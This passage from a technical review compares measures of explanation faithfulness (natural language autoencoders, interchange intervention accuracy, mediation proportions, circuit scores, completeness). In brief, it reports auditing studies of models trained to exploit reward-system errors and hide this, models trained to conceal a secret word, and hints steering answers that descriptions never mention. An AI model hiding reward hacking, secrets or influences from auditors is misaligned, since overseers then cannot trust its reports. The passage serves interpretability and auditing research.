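The proof shows that such codes are possible, but it doesn't show that training produces them. The initial summaries and the style penalty were meant to keep the text close to ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French, which is a form of same-reading replacement. FVE fell only slightly, which counts against codes in the wording or the order, but the test could miss a consistent exchange of meanings. If the reconstructor treated every expression for "penalised"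 as "rewarded", changing "penalised" to "punished" would make no difference. The reward experiment is better evidence against that exchange, since the edit moved the model's answers in the direction expected from the words' ordinary meanings.

Denamganaï then tested how much readers could learn from the descriptions. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. A judge, also a language model, read the NLA's description of one activation from the end of the conversation and picked an account. Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from another conversation. With $A$ as the share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one, and $A_0$ as that share with the wrong description, the score is

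$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If $A$ is 0.615 and $A_0$ is 0.56, the gain is about 12%.

That was the judge's gain with Qwen2.5-7B as the subject model. The gain was about 25% with Gemma-3-12B, and at least 92% when the judge read the conversation itself. Readers did much better when they only had to tell which of several conversations an account was about, with gains of 58% to 74% on Qwen. So the descriptions helped identify the conversation but preserved few of the details that separate a true account from a similar false one.

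A private code does not seem to be the reason. A reconstructor from a different NLA read the descriptions from Qwen's verbalizer about as well as the reconstructor trained with it. On Gemma, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did better in some tests, but it also separated true from false accounts poorly.

The test probably understates what an auditor could learn, because it uses the description of a single activation, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over many tokens. Another of Denamganaï's experiments is more worrying for auditors. A hint in the prompt had caused some of the subject models' answers, and a simple probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

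### How much the recent text explains

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) provides some of the most useful evidence for both sides. Mossing had also worked on the original NLA paper. The two trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training. Every test score improved at first. With longer training, some kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book had been written. The reconstructions were still getting better, so progress on the training target no longer reliably served the auditors' goal.

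One of Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs receives activations from 12 consecutive token positions and reconstructs the last activation. On average, its descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. As a control, they trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA.

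An explanation could therefore earn most of that score by repeating the last few words, without describing what the model did with them. The control shows that a good score does not require the whole input, which limits the argument by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that a verbalizer cannot simply reproduce an input longer than its description. The result applies most directly to the NLA with 12 positions, and the standard one copies much less. Bazzani and Mossing do not think copying is currently a major problem, since the 12-position NLA did about as well as the standard one on most of their tests. Still, an FVE of 0.8 would be easier to interpret alongside the score for the recent text alone.

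Some false claims seem avoidable. When Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accurate claims during a short final phase of training, accuracy rose substantially and most other scores held up. When the reward was in place throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead.

### The case for the descriptions

An explanation can be useful before anyone has shown that it is faithful, and the defenders have good evidence of this. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an automated auditor investigated a model trained to exploit known errors in its reward system and to hide this. With an NLA, the auditor could find the underlying cause without seeing the training data, which it could not reliably do with earlier tools. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about an author's age or native language and the period of a book. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately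 from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

The NLA's descriptions also reflect changes to activations that were not part of its training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations for words in the pattern "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions named the expected fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% in cases where the description of the third word alone had never mentioned the expected word. They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. The NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most of these models.

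These results show that the descriptions often match what an activation contains, in words that people understand correctly. Testing a claim about what the subject model does with that content still requires an intervention on the subject model.

### An explainer trained with swaps

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, bring such interventions into the training. Their method explains classifiers that take an image and a text, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. The classifier has an encoder, which produces a hidden vector $c$, and a final part $C_1$, which turns $c$ into a label. The explainer passes $c$ to a small language model, GPT-2, which writes an explanation. An aggregator then converts the language model's output back into a vector, and $C_2$, a network with the same structure as $C_1$, predicts the label from it. The loss has four terms:

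$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{swap}} + L_{\text{weights}}.$$

They reward generating explanations like those in the training data (which people wrote for two of the three datasets), predicting the same label as the classifier, producing the same output after matching swaps inside $C_1$ and $C_2$, and keeping the two networks' weights similar. Each swap covers a random 20% of the neurons. This is interchange training with the classifier as the high-level model.

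Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer becomes a causal abstraction of the classifier if $C_2$ matches $C_1$ and the language model and aggregator together return $c$ unchanged. But the aggregator receives the language model's scores for all of the roughly 50,000 words in its vocabulary, summed over the length of the text, rather than the explanation's words. These scores can carry $c$ to $C_2$ whatever the explanation says, so the theorem covers the scores and not the explanation that people read. A stricter design would give $C_2$ only the chosen words.

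The evaluation alters the hidden vector so that the classifier changes its label, then checks whether the explainer's label changes too. The score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which the language model produces usable text. CAuSE scored higher than two versions without the swap and weight terms in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. In one combination, on hateful memes, it scored 52.7, against 18.2 for a version trained only to write explanations. The gain came from more usable text (50% against 10%), as agreement on the usable cases was lower (55% against 83%).

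The measure also checks only the label, not the reason. One classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph showed a storm, and CAuSE produced the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a shortcut in the classifier. They could have tested this by giving the classifier the same photograph in colour.

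## Measures of partial faithfulness

Most systems with a readable channel also use a bypass to some extent, so researchers usually report an explanation's faithfulness as a percentage. These percentages measure different things, so a single system can score from 15% to 100%.

### One system, six scores

In a toy example, a system has to output a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The message and the bypass each carry a correct copy of the label. A flag outside the channel, unrelated to the label, determines which copy the system uses. The output follows the bypass on 70% of inputs and the message on 30%.

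**Agreement** is how often the output equals the message without any intervention. Here it is 100%, so someone who reads the message can predict the output in ordinary use.

**Added information.** Completeness, as Jia and colleagues define it, requires that the input provide no further information about the output once the message is known. Here the message already determines the output, so the input adds 0 bits. The score shows whether an observer who has the message would learn more about the output by also seeing the input.

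**IIA on random pairs.** After a swap, the flag and the bypass keep their values from the base input. The output follows the new message on 30% of inputs. On the other 70% it keeps the base's label, which happens to match the source's label half of the time:

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

This answers how often the high-level model predicts the result of a random swap.

**IIA on pairs with different labels.** The output can't match by chance on these pairs, so the score is 30%. It measures how often the output follows the message when the message conflicts with everything else.

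**$F_{\text{Strong}}$**, a score from Somov and colleagues, requires the output to agree with the message both before and after an edit. Suppose a user flips the message and the output follows on 30% of inputs. If the output also agreed with the original message on all of those inputs, the score is 30%. The score measures how often a consistent explanation also gives the user control.

**Accuracy lost** measures how much of the system's performance depends on the information in the message. If the researcher sets the message to 0 for every input, the system is still right on the 70% of inputs that follow the bypass. On the other 30%, it always outputs 0, which is right half of the time. Accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, a loss of 15 points.

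The table compares this system with one that uses only the bypass and one that uses only the message:

| Measure | Toy system | Bypass only | Message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement without intervention | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Information the input adds | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| IIA, random pairs | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| IIA, pairs with different labels | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| $F_{\text{Strong}}$, flipped message | 30% | 0% | 100% |
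| Accuracy lost, constant message | 15 points | 0 points | 50 points |

The two measures that involve no intervention cannot distinguish the three systems. The other four all place the toy system 30% of the way from "bypass only" to "message only", but a reader could not know that from "65%" or "15 points" alone.

### Chance and informative pairs

To make an IIA of 65% interpretable, a researcher can compare it with $\text{IIA}_0$, the score that a system would get if swaps had no effect on it:

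$$\frac{\text{IIA} - \text{IIA}_0}{1 - \text{IIA}_0} = \frac{0.65 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.30.$$

The correction matters because the uncorrected score depends on how common each label is. If there are ten equally common labels, a system that follows the message on 30% of inputs has an IIA of 37%. If there are two labels and one applies to 90% of inputs, the same system has an IIA of 87%. The corrected score is 0.30 in both cases.

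Another solution is to use only informative pairs, for which the high-level model predicts a different output after the swap. But this can reward a system that changes its output after any swap, regardless of the message's content. Suppose a system with two labels reverses its output whenever its message comes from another run. It passes on every informative pair and fails on every pair whose two runs have the same label. A test therefore needs both kinds of pair, with a separate score for each.

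*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models, builds this balance into some of its tests. One test checks whether part of a model's hidden state stores the continent that a city is on, by replacing that part's value with its value from a run on another city. The answer should change for the half of the prompts that ask for the continent and stay the same for the rest, which ask for the country or the language. A swap with no effect would be right about half the time, and so would one that replaced everything about the city. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the whole hidden vector scored 62% at the best layer, while the best method for isolating the continent scored 83%.

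The baseline differs by task. In two-digit addition, the variable is the carried 1 in sums such as 17 + 25. Half of the test pairs are random, and the swap should change the answer in about half of those. It should change the answer in all of the other pairs. A swap with no effect is therefore right about 25% of the time. On Gemma-2 2B, the methods averaged 29% to 33% across layers, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. The best result on Llama was 65%, and they were right to see only faint signs of success. Although 65% is well above 25%, a swap that reversed the carry every time, whatever the source, would have scored 75%.

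Informative pairs should also be ones for which the hypothesis and its rivals predict different outputs. For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark's high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, with the answer in second place, and the source question labels them P to S, with the answer in third place. The output should be C if the swapped part stores the position, and R if it stores the letter. If both questions used A to D, both hypotheses would predict C, so a perfect score could not show which was right.

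### The proportion of an effect that is mediated

Since direct and indirect effects add up to the total in a linear system, it is natural to ask what share of the total goes through the channel. If a unit change in the input changes the message by $a$, a unit change in the message changes the output by $b$, and the direct effect is $c'$, this share is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + c'}.$$

Statisticians use the term "proportion mediated" for the share of the total effect that goes through the message. In the toy system, changing the label from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1. On average, 0.3 of this goes through the message and 0.7 goes around it, so the proportion mediated is 30%.

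The proportion mediated stops making sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the indirect effect is 3 and the direct effect is −2. The total is then 1 and the proportion mediated is 300%, even though the bypass cancels two thirds of what the channel contributes. With the indirect effect still at 3, a direct effect of −2.9 would give 3,000%, −3 would make the total zero and the ratio undefined, and −4 would give −300%. The software described in *manymome* avoids the problem by computing the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

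*Intrinsic functional connectivity brain networks mediate effect of age on sociability* reports one such result, a proportion of 1.19 for one brain network, with an indirect effect of −0.22 and a direct effect of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion runs from 0.12 to 4.28. For a second network, whose estimated indirect and direct effects had the same sign, the proportion was 0.97 and the interval was almost as wide, from 0.12 to 3.80.

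A review, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, adds that the ratio is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 participants and can be large when the effects themselves are negligible. The second problem could easily arise with language models. If a hint raises the probability of an answer by 0.010, and 0.009 of that increase goes through the reasoning, the proportion mediated is 90%, even though the hint has almost no effect on the answer.

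Reporting both effects in their original units is safer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does this for hints in prompts. It separately estimates the direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer, with confidence intervals based on 10,000 resamples of the data. Its comparison of hint types suggests that a hint that reveals the answer outright encourages the model to rationalise, whereas with a subtler hint the reasoning still contributes to the decision.

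Even without opposing signs, the proportion doesn't show how the effect is spread over inputs. Suppose a second toy system has no flag and gives label 1 the probability $0.3m + 0.7r$, where $m$ and $r$ are the copies in the message and the bypass. Its average effects are again 0.3 and 0.7. But when the two copies conflict, the bypass's label is always more probable, so the system's IIA on pairs with different labels is 0%, compared with 30% for the system with the flag.

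### Average and worst-case error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, offer a more general way to grade a high-level model. They start from the observation that useful scientific models are rarely exact. The ideal gas law, for instance, is slightly wrong about every real gas. Their measure is the distance $d$ between the high-level model's prediction and what the low-level system does after an intervention, translated into high-level terms. In the strictest version, a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ approximates a network $\mathcal{N}$ to within $\alpha$ if

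$$\max_{i,\,x}\; d\Big(\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_i(x)\big),\; \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(x)\Big) \leq \alpha,$$

where $i$ ranges over the allowed interventions and $x$ over the inputs, and $\tau$ and $\omega$ translate states and interventions as before.

If some inputs are more likely than others, one can instead average the distance over inputs and take the worst intervention. Users who can tolerate small errors but not large ones can use the probability that the distance is at least some threshold $\beta$.

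The two toy systems show how much this choice matters. The intervention sets the message to 0 or 1, and the error is the difference between the predicted and actual probability of label 1. Half the time, the new message equals the old one and there is no error.

| Measure of error | System with a flag | System that mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Probability of an error of at least 0.5 | 35% | 50% |
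| Probability of an error of at least 0.8 | 35% | 0% |

The mixing system and the flag system have the same average error. The mixing system has a smaller worst-case error, but it does worse if errors of 0.5 are already unacceptable. IIA is an averaging measure, and the flag system's average error of 0.35 is 1 minus its IIA on random pairs.

Average error is a reasonable measure for a bird classifier whose mistakes do little harm. Worst-case error matters more where one failure could do serious harm, but a system that ignores its message on one input in a million can have the same worst-case error as one that always ignores it. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) takes an intermediate approach and combines the errors over a chosen range of environments. For the bird classifier, the range could include photographs taken at dusk.

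A high-level intervention can also correspond to many low-level ones. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone who sets a room to 70°F does not do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They therefore let the researcher assign a probability to each way of carrying out the intervention. "Grey wing present" could likewise mean a score of 0.51, 0.86 or 1, and if the network leaks, these may lead to different outputs. Researchers should therefore describe the scores they inserted when they report the error.

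Translation can also magnify small errors. Suppose an engineer compresses a classifier and no concept score moves by more than 0.02. A score of 0.51 may still become 0.49, which changes its reading from "present" to "absent". Beckers and colleagues show that a high-level model that fit the original network exactly may fit the altered one much less well, depending on how much the translation magnifies small differences. Repeating the test after compression is therefore worthwhile.

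### Graded scores for circuits

*MIB* also grades circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces everything outside the circuit with its values from a second input that has a different answer. Let $M$ be the average margin by which the network prefers the first input's answer to the second's. With $C$ as the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ as the full network and $\varnothing$ as the case where the researcher replaces everything, faithfulness is

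$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\mathcal{N}) - M(\varnothing)}.$$

The score $f$ is 0 if the circuit recovers none of the margin and 1 if it recovers all of it. In the toy system with a flag, the message can serve as the circuit, and the margin is 1 when the output matches the first input and −1 when it matches the second. Keeping only the message gives an average margin of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so $f = (-0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.30$, where the denominator already corrects for chance.

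Larger circuits usually recover more, so Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. They combine the results into two scores, with $k$ as the share of connections kept:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that help the network give the right answer, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full network. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half. CPR is then 1 and CMD is 0.5, whereas circuits that match the network at every size have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The value of $f$ can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out parts of the network that work against the right answer, much as a proportion mediated can exceed 100%.

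Nobody knows the best or worst possible value of either score for a real network, so random circuits serve as a reference. In *MIB*, random circuits had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, while circuits from the best method for each task and model had a CMD of 0.00 to 0.18.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the circuit's connections highest. The best method had an AUC of 0.81. Measuring the exact effect of each connection separately gave 0.28, worse than a random ranking at 0.44. This method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, which may partly explain the low score. They also note that the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing several together.

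### What the concepts contain and what the predictor uses

To estimate their completeness score $C$, the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts supply, Havasi and colleagues use a model with a side channel $z$ of unnamed concepts:

$$C \approx \frac{H(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid c)}\, p(y \mid c, z)\right]}{H(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\, p(y \mid c, z)\right]}.$$

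The denominator measures how well the model predicts the label when it computes $z$ from the input. The numerator measures the same thing when a small network $q$ predicts $z$ from the named concepts instead. If the label predictions are equally good, the named concepts contain all the information the model needs to predict the label that well.

Havasi and colleagues added concepts group by group in two tasks, predicting a warning score from hospital patients' vital signs and identifying bird species from photographs. The completeness score rose to 1 as the concepts became sufficient. For birds, it reached 1 while predictions from the true concepts were still becoming more accurate. They explain that a concept such as belly colour may identify a species without being visible in the photograph, so adding it helps a predictor that receives the true concepts.

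They also recommend using the score to measure how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra object that a model may not use its concepts even when the set is complete. Besides their linear predictor that ignores the concepts, they describe a model whose side channel produces a logical rule for each input. Suppose five concepts are true and the rule is "the label is true if all five concepts are true". The completeness score is high, but the side channel could equally have produced "the label is true if the first concept is true", or even "the label is true", which doesn't use the concepts at all.

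The toy system supports their objection. Its message fully determines the label, so completeness is 1, and it would still be 1 if the system never used the message. The score is still useful to a designer, because if completeness is 1 and the model depends on its bypass, the problem must be in the predictor or the training, and adding concepts will not help.

Debot and Marra's own Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) has a similar weakness. It compares the ordinary prediction with one in which the bypass no longer depends on the input, but it averages over the bypass's possible values before choosing a label. If the bypass in the toy system includes the flag, the averaged prediction gives the message's label a probability of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. This is above one half, so the chosen label never changes and the SIS is 100%. The SIS would still be 100% if the system followed its message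 on only 1% of inputs, because the probability would be 0.505.

Resampling the bypass from one other input at a time, and counting the changes before averaging, avoids this problem. In the toy system, the output stays the same 65% of the time when the replacement comes from a random input, and 30% of the time when it comes from an input with a different label.

### What to report together

Three results are enough to describe the toy system. Its output equals the message on every ordinary input, follows a replacement message from an input with a different label 30% of the time, and does not change when the replacement comes from an input with the same label. Replacing everything outside the channel instead would add no information, because it creates the same mixtures of message and bypass. With values from an input with a different label, the output would change in the 70% of cases where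 it does not follow the message. The two tests can give different results when the researcher replaces only part of the message or only part of the rest, and a report should then include both.

For a real system, the report should also include:

- the definition of the channel, and the score of a system on which the swaps have no effect
- the result of replacing messages with others that have the same reading, since none of the figures above reveals leakage
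- the direct and indirect effects in their original units, if the output is a number or a probability
- separate results for different kinds of input, because an average of 30% could mean that the output always follows the message in daylight photographs and never at dusk
- the number of independent inputs, with a confidence interval

The last item would change how readers interpret some published results. The fact-checking task of Somov and colleagues has 178 claims, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Their chemistry task has 1,233 answers, which reduces the margin to about 3 points. Each layer-by-layer profile that Sathyanarayanan and colleagues plot for an individual model covers 20 questions, too few to compare models with similar scores.

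| Measure | What the researcher changes | What counts as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, including $F_{\text{ID}}$ | Nothing | The output matches the message | Any bypass that agrees with the message |
| IIA, one variable | The variable's units | The output is the one the high-level model predicts | A bypass that matters only when several variables conflict with it |
| IIA, whole message | The whole message | The output is the source's | Rare failures, leakage, and a direct computation that takes over only when it agrees with the message |
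| Strict IIA | Parts outside the high-level model | The output stays the same | Redundant parts, if changed one at a time |
| SIS | The bypass, made independent of the input | The prediction stays the same | A bypass whose influence averages out |
| Completeness score | Nothing | The concepts supply all the information about the label | Whether the predictor uses the concepts |
| Leakage scores (CTL and ICL) | Nothing | Predicted concepts carry no more information than true ones | Codes spread over several concepts, and whether the system uses the surplus |
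| Same-reading replacement | The message, but not its reading | The output stays the same | Any code that the replacement preserves |
| $F_{\text{Strong}}$ | A written intermediate structure | The answer fits the structure before and after the edit | Where the answer comes from when nobody edits the structure |
| CoT Mediation Index | Hidden states at the reasoning positions, in one layer | The answer becomes less probable than after a control change | The size of the effect, and information already copied elsewhere |
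| KL measures | Attention from the answer to the prompt or the reasoning | Hiding the prompt matters little, and hiding the reasoning matters a lot | Information about the prompt in the reasoning's hidden states |
| Gradient measures | Nothing (they estimate the effect of tiny changes) | Most of the sensitivity is to the reasoning | Effects of larger changes, and differences in length |
| Proportion mediated | The message and the rest, separately | Most of the total effect goes through the message | Opposing effects, and effects too small to matter |
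| Worst-case abstraction error | Anything the high-level model covers | The largest error is small | How common large errors are |
| CPR and CMD | Everything outside a circuit | The circuit preserves the network's preference for the answer | What the circuit's parts represent |
| Fraction of variance explained | Nothing in the subject model | The rebuilt activation is close to the original | Whether the subject model uses what the description preserves |
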